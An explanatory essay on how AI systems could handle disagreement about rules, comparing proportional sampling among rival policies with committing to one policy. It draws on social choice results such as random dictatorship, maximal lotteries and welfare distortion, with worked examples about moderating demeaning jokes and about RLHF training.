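# Sampling among incompatible policies or committing to one: how an AI system should decide when people disagree about its rules

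## Two ways to act on disagreement about rules

Many AI systems apply rules to large numbers of people, for example to decide which posts stay on a platform, which patients are treated first, or which requests a chatbot grants. People often disagree about these rules, and better information does not always end the disagreement. Two people can understand a post the same way and still disagree about whether it should stay up. The designer can then have the system choose among the competing rules at random, with probabilities that match their support, or apply one rule to everyone.

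Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision, has long dealt with versions of this problem. AI developers ran into it partly by accident. A common way to shape a language model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, a second model learns from many such picks to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats these people as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared view. But conflicts are common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from earlier projects with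 trained labellers. When people want different things, fitting one score to all of them settles the disagreement without anyone openly choosing how.

### Policies, rivals and 100 jokes

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the system does in every case it may meet. Removing one post is a decision, but "remove demeaning jokes" is a policy because it also settles what happens to later posts. People have views about policies as well as about single cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as holding several "priorities", such as saving as many people as possible or avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups, each of which ranks whole policies. Some priorities can't be assessed one case at a time. Whether a harm is disproportionate, for example, depends on what the policy does to everyone else, so a person who sees only one case has to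 guess at the rest, and this guessing may make their answers look inconsistent.

Two policies are *rivals* when they lead to different decisions in at least some cases, so that no system can follow both. On one platform, say, 60% of users back policy R, which is to remove demeaning jokes, and the other 40% back policy K, which is to keep them unless they threaten someone. R and K lead to the same decision on most posts. Under both, holiday photos stay up and demeaning jokes that contain a threat come down. The policies differ on demeaning jokes that threaten nobody. Suppose users post 100 of those in a week.

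*Proportional sampling* means following each rival policy with a probability equal to its share of support. For each post, the system applies R with a probability of 60% and K with a probability of 40%. About 60 posts come down and about 40 stay up. The number of removals varies from week to week, and anything from 50 to 70 would be normal. Which posts are removed doesn't depend on anything in the posts themselves.

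A *committed policy* is one policy that the system applies to all cases until the people in charge openly revise it. A system committed to R removes all 100 jokes, and one committed to K keeps them all. Committing to a single policy doesn't settle which one to choose. The platform need not adopt the larger camp's policy, and it may end up with a third that neither camp started with.

If the system commits to R, R's supporters agree with all 100 of the week's decisions and K's supporters agree with none. If it samples, R's supporters agree with about 60 and K's supporters with about 40. Sampling therefore lowers the average share of decisions that a user agrees with from 60% to 52% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%), but K's supporters no longer disagree with every decision.

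### Where chance can enter

In the example, the platform rolls the die again for every post, which is a *draw per decision*. It could instead roll once for each person or case file (a *draw per person*), so that all of one user's posts fall under R and all of her neighbour's under K. Or it could roll once for the whole system (a *single draw*), with a 60% chance that R governs everybody from then on. Before any roll, every joke has the same 60% chance of removal in all three versions, but the resulting patterns of decisions differ a great deal.

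Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, discuss random dictatorship, the voting rule that picks one person at random and enacts that person's favourite option. They describe both a single draw and a new draw for each query. They also show how a developer could build the lottery into one fixed model whose random outputs reproduce it on average. Language models commonly produce their answers by sampling, so a system may be making a draw for each decision even if nobody decided to use a lottery.

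*Randomness inside a policy* is the use of chance in carrying out a policy that everybody already follows. Suppose the platform commits to R and adds an audit in which human reviewers recheck 5 of every 100 removals, picked at random so that nobody can predict which ones. Every post faces R, and chance only determines which removals are rechecked for mistakes in applying it. If K's supporters all came to accept R, proportional sampling among policies would stop because only R would be left to draw, but the audits would continue because moderators would still make mistakes.

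The line between sampling and committing to one policy can blur. A community might vote unanimously to settle its joke cases with a weighted die, which makes the die part of a policy they all accept. Machine-learning vocabulary blurs the line further. Halpern and colleagues define a stochastic policy as one that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so a system that samples between R and K already counts as one policy. This definition is mathematically fine, but it hides the purpose of the randomness, which is what people are arguing about. An audit uses chance to check how well one rule works, while proportional sampling uses it to divide decisions between camps that want different rules.

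### Why proportional sampling attracts people

If an AI system commits to the majority's policy, a minority of 40% gets as little as a minority of 4%, every time. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for models that apply the preferences of dominant groups to everyone. Some measurements support this complaint. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. They call the extreme case, in which minority views almost disappear from a model's output, preference collapse.

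Their explanation starts from a near tie. If 51% of labellers prefer one answer, an accurate scoring model rates that answer slightly higher, and a language model that only maximises the score then gives it every time. Standard RLHF adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this does not restore the 51 to 49 split, because the penalty passes on any bias the starting model had. Xiao and colleagues show that this happens even when the scores capture human preferences perfectly.

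Majority rule is also unstable near a tie. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups with population shares of ½ + ε and ½ − ε. Under majority rule, when ε goes from just below zero to just above it, the probabilities that the system gives to the two options flip from (0, 1) to (1, 0). On the platform, a rise in support for R from 49% to 51% would take a majority-following system from removing none of the 100 jokes to removing all of them, while a sampling system would go from about 49 removals to about 51. This smoother response is useful in practice because support is measured by surveys, and a survey with a three-point margin of error cannot distinguish 49% from 51%.

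Both attractions are real, but the second is weaker than it looks. Only the totals change smoothly, while each user whose joke is at stake still gets all or nothing. A platform that commits to one policy can also avoid abrupt changes after a two-point swing if it revises the policy openly and only after a clear and lasting change in opinion. The first attraction is harder to answer, because a steady policy doesn't help a camp that is always on the losing side.

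### Matching a population's answers

In AI research, the proportional idea is called *distributional pluralism*. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe three ways a language model could reflect a range of human views. An Overton pluralistic model lays out all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer to a given prompt as often as a reference population does. If someone asked such a model 1,000 times whether demeaning jokes should come down, about 600 of the answers would be yes.

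Sorensen and colleagues had mostly descriptive uses in mind. Researchers could simulate a population with many artificial agents, test a survey on a model before giving it to people, improve the design of the questions, or study the internet as a cultural artefact. These uses depend on the spread of answers, so a simulated electorate in which everyone held the majority view would be useless.

Sorensen and colleagues also describe the limits of this approach. The model gives common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. Somebody has to choose the reference population, and it is unclear which one suits a general chatbot. For many open-ended questions, frequency data may not exist. Randomness is also unwanted where a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. Moderation seems closer to customer support than to a survey. When Sorensen and colleagues mention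 moderation, they suggest a different tool, a "jury" of modelled people whose separate ratings a formula combines into a single score.

Their measurements suggested that ordinary alignment training moves models away from the distributional ideal. They compared models' answers to questions from international surveys with the answers of people in the United States, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance was 0.36 before alignment training and 0.52 after it. The distance also increased in nearly all of their other comparisons.

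### From describing opinion to acting on it

Much of the work since then has tried to close that gap. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how well 45 models could predict the spread of human responses across 20 datasets. On their scale a model scores 0 if it does no better than treating all options as equally likely, and 100 for a perfect match. The best scored 40.80. Training models to follow instructions helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt on questions where they divide, which are of course the ones that matter here. (The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.)

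In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built a training method for this purpose from more than 40 data sources with many valid outputs. They report that it often improved the match on datasets outside the training material. In a much smaller experiment, described in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on the answer shares from American opinion surveys. On questions the model had not seen, its average distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. When Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud* instead, it lost its creative abilities as a side effect. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they pursue. Of the 38 entries (a paper could count more than once), 18 were distributional,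 16 steerable and 4 Overton.

The idea also began to move from describing people to acting on their behalf. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a method for estimating a population's opinions, but lists decision support in policy design and health guidance among its uses. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach, then states that a model's sampling *should* reflect a population's divisions. Kim and colleagues go furthest and make proportionality a requirement on what the system does. The probability that it chooses an option must at least loosely track the share of people who rank that option first.

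An example from Xiao and colleagues shows how easily the two purposes are confused. A restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and it matters a lot whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. The chain therefore has good reason to want a model that can estimate the shares, but not one that recommends the vegan dish 20% of the time. The manager needs to see the distribution, and one random answer from it hardly helps.

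Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction in general terms, between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion ought to preserve the distribution, but a policy that aims at fairness may have good reason to depart from it, for instance by putting the worst-served group first. So a model that closely matches the 60/40 split has learned what the platform's users think, but whether a random draw should decide what happens to their posts remains an open question.

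Simulated survey respondents can contradict each other without harming the survey. But if the platform samples among policies, it can remove one user's joke and leave up the same joke from another user, and both can ask why. Which features of a task make a single policy necessary?

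## What social choice theory proves about lotteries

The simplest case to analyse is a group making a choice only once, and even then chance can be hard to avoid. If one of two people wants option *a* and the other wants *b*, any way of choosing without chance favours one of the people or one of the options. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of voting rules that use chance, starts from this example and adds that ordinary voting rules usually break ties by drawing lots.

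Why a group should draw lots is less obvious when one camp is larger than when there is a tie. The best-known argument for a lottery between unequal camps is about honesty.

### Honest voting and random dictatorship

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, the only strategyproof rule that always picks a single winner without using chance is a dictatorship, in which the same person decides every time.

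Brandt considers Gibbard's 1977 result about rules that use chance much more encouraging. It shows that when there are at least three options and everyone ranks them without ties, random dictatorships are the only rules that are both strategyproof and *ex post* efficient. A rule is ex post efficient, meaning efficient when judged after the draw, if it never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one. If each person is equally likely to be the dictator, each option wins with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first. For policies, this is proportional sampling with a single draw.

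Random dictatorship has both properties. Your ballot matters only if the draw picks you, and then the option you ranked first wins, so lying can only stop your favourite from winning. The winner is also somebody's favourite, so there can't be another option that everybody prefers.

Only lotteries over dictators are both strategyproof and efficient. If a rule gave an option extra probability for being many people's second choice, for example, a voter could rank that option last and shift some of its probability to her favourite. Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule amounts to a lottery over very simple rules, in each of which either one person's ballot determines the result or only two fixed options can ever win. Efficiency rules out most of these. If only *a* and *b* can win, the rule is inefficient whenever everybody prefers *c*. If one person's ballot determines the result but she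 doesn't get her favourite under some rankings, the rule is inefficient when everyone shares one of those rankings.

The same argument shows why Gibbard needed three options. If *a* and *b* are the only options, there is no *c* for the rule to leave out, and majority voting is also strategyproof, since voting for the option you like less can never help you. So for a platform choosing between just two policies, R (remove demeaning jokes) and K (keep them unless they threaten someone), the goal of honest voting gives no reason to prefer a lottery to a majority vote.

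Gibbard's standard of honesty is also very strict. His voters submit rankings, and a rule fails if lying would help a voter under even one set of preference strengths that fits her ranking, however far-fetched. Brandt therefore asks whether less random rules might satisfy a weaker standard. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that random dictatorship also loses its special status in a setting closer to AI training, where every query has two possible answers and a person's total welfare is the sum of what she gets from each query. A majority vote on every query is also strategyproof there, because with two options and welfare that adds up across queries, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly on one query to influence another.

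### What the lottery costs

Brandt works through a case with three voters, two of whom prefer *a* to *b*. Under the proportional lottery, those two each get their way with probability 2/3 and the third voter does with probability 1/3, so the average probability is 5/9. Under majority rule, *a* always wins and the average is 2/3. More generally, if the larger camp has a share *p* of the population, the lottery lowers the average probability of getting one's way by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The loss is 8 percentage points for the platform's 60/40 split. It reaches its maximum of 12.5 points when the larger camp has 75%, and it is zero when the camps are equal or everybody agrees.

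In return, the minority gets a chance of having its way. But in the three-voter case, the lottery has a one-in-three chance of picking an option that two of the voters oppose. Brandt warns that such results may meet strong resistance.

The loss can be much larger when there is a good compromise. Suppose somebody on the platform proposes policy C, which keeps demeaning jokes but hides them behind a warning that readers have to click through. R and K are each worth 1 to their backers and 0 to everyone else, while C is worth 0.8 to everybody. Nobody ranks C first, so random dictatorship never picks it. It picks R with probability 0.6 and K with probability 0.4, so the lottery is worth 0.6 to R's backers and 0.4 to K's backers, while C would give everyone 0.8.

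Before the draw, every user would therefore be better off trading the lottery for C, or for any other compromise worth more than 0.6 to everyone. The lottery still passes the test of ex post efficiency, because R's backers wouldn't swap R for C if the draw produced R, and K's backers wouldn't swap K for C if it produced K. But judged *ex ante*, meaning before the draw and by people's chances, the lottery is far from efficient.

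A better rule for counting rankings wouldn't fully solve this. R's backers rank the policies R, C, K and K's backers rank them K, C, R. They would submit the same rankings if C were worth only 0.1 to everybody, which would make C a bad choice. To tell the two cases apart, the platform has to ask how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Random dictatorship avoids exaggeration by counting only first choices, so it misses every compromise that nobody ranks first.

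### Maximal lotteries

Other lotteries use more of each ranking. The most important is the *maximal lottery*, which no other lottery beats in expected majority support.

The majority margin between two options is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Two lotteries can be compared by the average margin when one option is drawn at random from each. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. This is the same as playing optimally in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where two players each secretly name an option and the player whose option loses the majority vote pays the margin to the other. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists.

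Brandt gives an example with five voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| 1 | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Here *a* beats *b* by 3 votes to 2, *b* beats *c* by 4 to 1, and *c* beats *a* by 3 to 2. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another option.

The lottery picks *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities *p*(*a*), *p*(*b*) and *p*(*c*). Against *a*, it gains a margin of 1 when it draws *c* and loses 1 when it draws *b*, so *p*(*c*) must be at least *p*(*b*). Against *b*, it gains 1 when it draws *a* and loses 3 when it draws *c*, so *p*(*a*) must be at least 3*p*(*c*). Against *c*, it gains 3 when it draws *b* and loses 1 when it draws *a*, so 3*p*(*b*) must be at least *p*(*a*). All three conditions hold only if *p*(*b*) = *p*(*c*) and *p*(*a*) = 3*p*(*c*). The maximal lottery is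 therefore 3/5 for *a*, 1/5 for *b* and 1/5 for *c*.

Random dictatorship gives probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, matching the shares of first choices. This lottery isn't maximal, because choosing *a* with certainty would beat it by an average of a fifth of a vote.

If one option beats each of the others head to head (voting theorists call it a Condorcet winner), the maximal lottery always picks it, because any lottery that sometimes picked something else would lose to it on average. On the platform, R beats both K and C by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery always picks R. Maximal lotteries randomize only where no option beats all the others, regardless of the size of the minority. A minority of 40% therefore gets nothing here, as it would under majority rule.

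They are also open to strategic voting, as Gibbard's theorem implies. Kim and colleagues construct a case with three groups, each close to a third of the population, in which honest reports make the first group's favourite win with certainty. The third group is evenly split over the other two groups' favourites. If its members all pretend to prefer the second group's favourite to the first group's, they create a cycle. The probability that their own favourite wins then rises towards 1 as the three groups approach equal size.

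The case for maximal lotteries rests more on consistency. For example, if two separate electorates arrive at the same lottery, they should also arrive at it when they vote together. An earlier theorem characterized maximal lotteries through such consistency requirements, but its proof used a model without individual voters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to elections with a finite number of voters.

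### The proposal to train models on maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose that developers use maximal lotteries to align language models. They start from the premise that RLHF already applies a voting rule that isn't very good. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a scoring model that can give every response its own score, the scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda rule. Under that rule, an option earns one point for every option below it on each ballot.

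The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options, which is often what people want from a compromise. But it can overrule a majority because of an option that has no chance of winning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red earns 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people like blue best. If green weren't on the list, blue would win by three votes to two.

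The Borda rule is also sensitive to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model can express one answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of versions in the training data can change the scores. Maximal lotteries don't have this problem when the versions are clones, meaning that everyone ranks them next to each other. Adding clones of one answer doesn't change the probabilities of the other answers.

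Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend that developers skip the single score. Developers would instead train the model to give answers that a randomly chosen person would prefer to those of a rival model, which improves during training too. Other researchers had already developed this technique, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose one at random. The technique needs only pairwise comparisons, which developers already collect.

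They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons per experiment and a single prompt asking for a favourite colour. In the example with five people, the model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, and the one trained towards a maximal lottery almost always answered blue. When the simulated preferences formed a perfect cycle, the second model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it. These experiments confirm that the training does what the theory predicts in a toy setting, but they are weak evidence about real disagreements over rules.

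The proposal is also further from proportional sampling than the word "lottery" suggests, because a model trained this way commits to the majority's favourite whenever there is one.

### Learning proportions from comparisons

Kim and colleagues want the opposite and start from two axioms. The first, population-proportional alignment, requires the ratio of an option's probability to the share of people who rank it first to be at least some positive number α, which can depend on the population. Exact proportionality means α = 1, and α = 0.5 means that every option gets at least half of its proportional share. The second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can achieve by misreporting. If the group's share is *w*, the probability of its favourite can't exceed γ₁*w* + γ₂, where the two constants add up to 1 and γ₁ is positive, so a group can be certain of getting its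 favourite only if it is the entire population.

Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms. Majority rule violates proportionality because it gives a minority's option probability zero. No rule can be proportional in this sense and always choose the Condorcet winner. If voters split 60/40 between two options, the Condorcet winner must get probability 1, but proportionality requires the other option to get more than 0.

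But developers can't learn random dictatorship from the data they usually have. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with two populations:

| Population | Rankings | First choices for *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third each: *a b c*, *b a c*, *c a b* | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | Two thirds *a b c*, one third *c b a* | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *a* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *b* to *c*. Pooled pairwise comparisons are therefore identical, although random dictatorship should pick *b* a third of the time in population 1 and never in population 2. This problem comes from the data rather than the voting rule. A platform could avoid it by asking users for their favourite policy, and with only two policies a comparison already reveals the favourite.

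Their algorithm uses an upper bound in place of the missing information. Everyone who ranks an option first also chooses it in every head-to-head comparison, so the share of people who rank it first can't exceed its worst head-to-head result. The algorithm makes each option's probability proportional to this worst result. In the example, the worst results are 2/3 for *a*, 1/3 for *b* and 1/3 for *c*, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Whichever of the two populations is real, every option gets at least three quarters of its fair share.

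The guaranteed fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the worst results, so developers can calculate it from the data. It can be low, and no method based only on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/*M* for every population when there are *M* options. The protection against misreporting is weaker than under random dictatorship. The proof implies that a group with a share *w* can't raise the probability of its favourite above 1/(2 − *w*). For a group of 40%, that limit is 62.5%, compared with 40% under random dictatorship.

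The algorithm has an interesting effect on the platform's compromise. C's worst result is 40%, against R. K's worst result is also 40%, and R's is 60%. So the algorithm picks R with probability 3/7 and K and C with probability 2/7 each, and both camps do better than under random dictatorship:

| Rule | Value to R's backers | Value to K's backers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
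| Majority rule or maximal lottery | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Algorithm based on worst head-to-head results | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Policy C for everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

This improvement is partly luck. C gets a chance only because the algorithm uses an upper bound of 40% on C's first-choice support, which is actually zero. C would get the same chance even if it were worth 0.1 to everybody.

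Kim and colleagues also add a setting, β, that moves the system gradually from proportionality towards majority rule. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured the win rate, which is how often a random person would prefer the system's film to one picked with equal chances from all 20. RLHF had a win rate of 0.78 and Nash learning 0.77, but both had an α of 0, so at least one film that some people liked best had no chance of being picked. The proportional algorithm had a win rate of 0.60 and an α of 0.49. As β increased, its win rate rose to 0.78 and its α fell to 0. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under Nash learning, but by less than 0.001 under the proportional algorithm with β set to 1.

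The results for language models are less convincing. With ten colours and 1,000 simulated people, a three-billion-parameter model trained for proportionality reached an α of only 0.09, so some colour got about a tenth of its fair share. Its win rate was 0.62. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate scoring model, had an α of 0 but a win rate of 0.86. In two further tests with simulated groups of 80% and 20%, the proportional method had a somewhat higher α than DPO (0.14 against 0.13, and 0.50 against 0.38) and a win rate about one percentage point lower. The theory gives developers a way to aim for proportionality, but these models were still quite far from it.

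### How much welfare a lottery can lose

All of these rules use rankings or comparisons and ignore how much is at stake for each person, which can lead to very bad outcomes. Suppose 99 readers would each get 1 unit of enjoyment from a joke, while the person it mocks would lose 150 units. Removing the joke is better by 51 units. If one of the 100 people is picked at random to decide, the joke stays up with probability 99%, which leaves the group about 25 units worse off on average than a coin flip would. This loss grows as the joke hurts its target more.

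Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare the highest achievable total welfare with the welfare under random dictatorship, measuring both relative to what a coin flip would give. Social choice theorists call the worst-case ratio between the two a rule's *distortion*, and for random dictatorship it has no upper limit in this setting. The worst cases involve a few people who care intensely and a large majority that leans slightly the other way. Majority rule would keep the joke up every time, so this isn't really an argument against chance.

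They also prove that the welfare loss can't exceed a fixed constant times the average distance between individual preferences and the population's mean preference. So if people want similar things, it matters little whose preferences the system follows.

To see how large the loss is in practice, they estimated individual preferences from four sets of human choices and calculated how much welfare random dictatorship would lose in each:

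| Choices | Average majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which response a language model gives | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The majority margin is the gap between the larger and the smaller side on an average question. For kidneys it corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17, and for trolley problems to about 70 to 30. The losses stay limited because these data don't contain the extreme pattern of an intense minority against a lukewarm majority. With kidneys and food donation, people mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favour and differed over how much weight to give them. With trolley problems and model responses, they more often also disagreed about whether a feature should count for or against. But the losses follow the margin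 more closely than they follow this distinction, since food donation had larger losses than model responses.

The percentages also depend on the coin-flip baseline. On the platform, a coin flip between R and K satisfies 50% of people on average, the proportional lottery satisfies 52%, and committing to R satisfies 60%. The lottery therefore loses 8 of the 10 points (80%) that the platform could gain over a coin flip. By this measure, the lottery does much worse in a close disagreement where everybody cares equally than in any of the four datasets.

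The exact numbers should be treated with some caution because the food data come from only 19 people, and the estimated preferences for trolley problems predicted just 60% of the choices set aside for testing. The averages also don't show that random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly across people than RLHF or straightforward welfare maximization did when people were assumed to choose with little randomness. Even so, it left some people in the data on model responses worse off than a coin flip would have.

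Lotteries do better under a different model of welfare. Suppose each person holds a position on a line, and her loss from a policy is the distance between her position and the policy. R is at 0 and K is at 2. Half the people are at 0, and the other half are at 1, leaning very slightly towards K. The vote is a tie, but the average loss is 0.5 under R and 1.5 under K. In the mirror image of this population, the vote is also a tie, but K is the better policy. A rule that uses only rankings and no chance must pick the same policy in both cases, so in one of them it picks the policy with three times the average loss of the better one. A fair coin gives an average loss of 1 in both cases, which is twice that of the better policy. No lottery based on rankings can guarantee a lower ratio, because it has to give at least one of the tied policies half the probability or more, and that policy may be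 the worse one.

Random dictatorship always stays below a factor of 3 in this model, however many policies there are. Suppose the draw picks Ann. Her favourite policy is at least as close to her as the best policy, *o*, is. Anyone else, say Ben, can reach Ann's favourite by going first to *o*, then to Ann, and then to her favourite, so his distance from it is at most his distance from *o* plus twice Ann's distance from *o*. Averaged over everyone the draw might pick, the total distance from the chosen policy is at most 3 − 2/*n* times the total distance from *o*, where *n* is the number of people.

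The limit exists because distances rule out cases like the mocking joke. If one person loses 150 units when the platform swaps one policy for another, the two policies must be at least 150 units apart, so the other 99 people can't be close to both. Whether real disagreements over rules look more like distances or like the joke is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by rule. The distance model does show that choosing by chance limits the damage when a group can't tell who cares most.

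### One choice, made once

Gibbard's theorem is about a group that chooses once. People rank complete options, and one draw picks the winner for everybody. A platform could follow this procedure by drawing R or K once and applying the result to every user from then on.

Random dictatorship over whole policies is ex post efficient, but drawing again for each joke may not be. After 100 jokes, a platform that does this has produced one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of removals, almost certainly one that neither camp would have ranked first. If people mind that the same joke stays up for one user and comes down for another, both camps might prefer either R or K to that pattern.

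Brandt mentions that a lottery's probabilities can also represent shares of something divisible, such as time or money. A group can then give each option its share without a draw that might leave a majority unhappy. Repeated sampling comes close to this, since R applies to about 60 of the 100 jokes and K to about 40. But the comparison works only if applying R to 60 jokes is worth 60% as much as applying it to all 100. A budget or a week of air time can be divided this way, but a rule may lose much of its value if the platform applies it only some of the time.

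## When sampling and a single policy give the same result

If applying R to 60 of the week's 100 jokes is worth exactly 60% as much as applying it to all of them, each person's expected welfare is the same whether the platform draws a policy for every joke, for every user, or once for everybody. This is the strongest technical reply to worries about repeated sampling, and it is correct under its assumptions.

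The main assumption is *additive welfare*, meaning that the value of many decisions is the sum of their separate values. Suppose one of R's supporters gains 1 unit whenever a joke comes down. If the system draws a policy separately for each decision, each of the 100 jokes has a 60% chance of coming down, so she can expect 60 units. If it draws once for all 100, she has a 60% chance of getting 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, which also averages 60. A single draw makes the 100 outcomes correlated, but correlation doesn't change the average of a sum.

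Wojtowicz and colleagues generalize this fact to AI systems, including fixed models and models trained on pooled human labels.

### The impact vector

In the model, a system answers queries that each have two possible answers. A list of features describes each answer, and each person gives a weight to every feature. An answer's value to that person is the weighted sum of its features.

The simplest case has one feature, which is how much demeaning content an answer removes. Half of the platform's jokes are mild and half are harsh. Removing a mild joke scores 1, removing a harsh one scores 2, and keeping a joke scores 0. R's supporters give this feature a weight of +1 and K's supporters give it −1.

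The system's *impact* summarizes what it does across all queries. For each joke, the difference between the two answers' scores is multiplied by the probability of removal minus ½, the coin-flip baseline. The results are then averaged over all the jokes. A system that always removes jokes has an impact of 1 × ½ on the mild ones and 2 × ½ on the harsh ones, which averages 0.75. A system that always keeps them has an impact of −0.75. When there are more features, repeating the calculation for each one gives a list of numbers called the *impact vector*, which had 5 entries in the kidney data and 15 in the data on language model responses.

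A person's welfare is her weights multiplied by the system's impact, because her weights are the same for every query and factor out of the average. A system that follows R therefore gives R's supporters 0.75 units per joke more than a coin flip would, and K's supporters 0.75 units less. The system affects each person's welfare only through its impact, and welfare is linear in impact, so if one system's impact lies halfway between those of two others, each person's welfare does too.

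### One person for everything or a new one each time

Suppose the platform draws one policy for all the jokes, R with probability 0.6 and K with probability 0.4. The expected impact is 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15. If it draws separately for each joke, every joke comes down with probability 0.6, which is 0.1 above ½. The mild jokes contribute 0.1 and the harsh ones 0.2, so the average is also 0.15. Under either procedure, R's supporters can expect 0.15 units per joke more than from a coin flip, and K's supporters 0.15 less.

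The general argument works the same way. If the system draws one person and answers every query as she would, the probability of an answer to any one query is the total weight of the people who prefer that answer. The probability is the same if it draws a new person for each query. Expected impact depends on each query's probabilities separately, so it is also the same under both procedures. Since welfare is linear in impact, each individual's expected welfare is the same too, not only the average. So if misreporting can't raise a person's expected welfare under one procedure, it can't under the other.

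### Compiling the lottery into one model

To run such a lottery literally, a developer would need a separate model, or at least a separate add-on, for each of the 2,387 people in the data on language model responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single fixed model can often replace them.

They assume that the model uses an S-shaped logistic curve to turn a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and larger scores bring the probability closer to 100% without ever reaching it. They prove that the achievable impacts form a solid shape without dents, so a weighted average of achievable impacts always lies inside the shape or on its edge. Each point inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the model's parameters, ignoring parameter changes that affect no answer. A developer can therefore calculate the lottery's expected impact and look for the setting that produces it.

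On the platform, the target is 0.15, which a compiled model reaches if its score is 0.244 times the difference between the answers. This model removes about 56% of the mild jokes and 62% of the harsh ones, whereas the lottery removes 60% of both. Each person's expected welfare is still the same under the model as under the lottery, because the slightly larger loss to K's supporters on the harsh jokes offsets their slightly smaller loss on the mild ones.

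An exact match is impossible when the target lies on the edge of the shape, which can happen when everybody agrees. For example, R and K both remove demeaning jokes that contain a threat, so the lottery always removes them. A model on the logistic curve can only get close, removing 99.3% of them with a score of 5 and 99.995% with a score of 10. A series of models with ever larger parameters approaches the lottery's impact, but limits on parameter size may stop a developer from getting as close as she would like.

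Compiling puts the randomness inside one model but doesn't remove it. Two identical jokes can still get different decisions, so the platform has not committed to R, K or any other policy that gives identical jokes the same decision.

### Pooled labels and the random labeller

A developer may end up with this lottery without planning it. In the model of RLHF that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the developer pools everyone's labels, ignores who gave them, and fits a single set of parameters. For each query, the error is the gap between the model's probability for an answer and the share of labels that favour it. The fitting stops when these errors, each multiplied by the query's difference in features, average zero.

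This condition means that the fitted model has the same effect as a system that picks a random labeller at each query and copies her answer. If 60% of the labels on every joke favour removal, the fitted model has a parameter of 0.244 and gives everyone the same expected result as the 60/40 lottery.

The limit on pooled comparisons that Kim and colleagues found doesn't apply here, because every query has only two answers. But the equivalence holds only if the model keeps answering with its fitted probabilities. In practice, RLHF usually then trains the system to maximise its score, which can cause the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues describe. The random labeller is therefore a better description of the fitted preferences than of a finished chatbot's behaviour.

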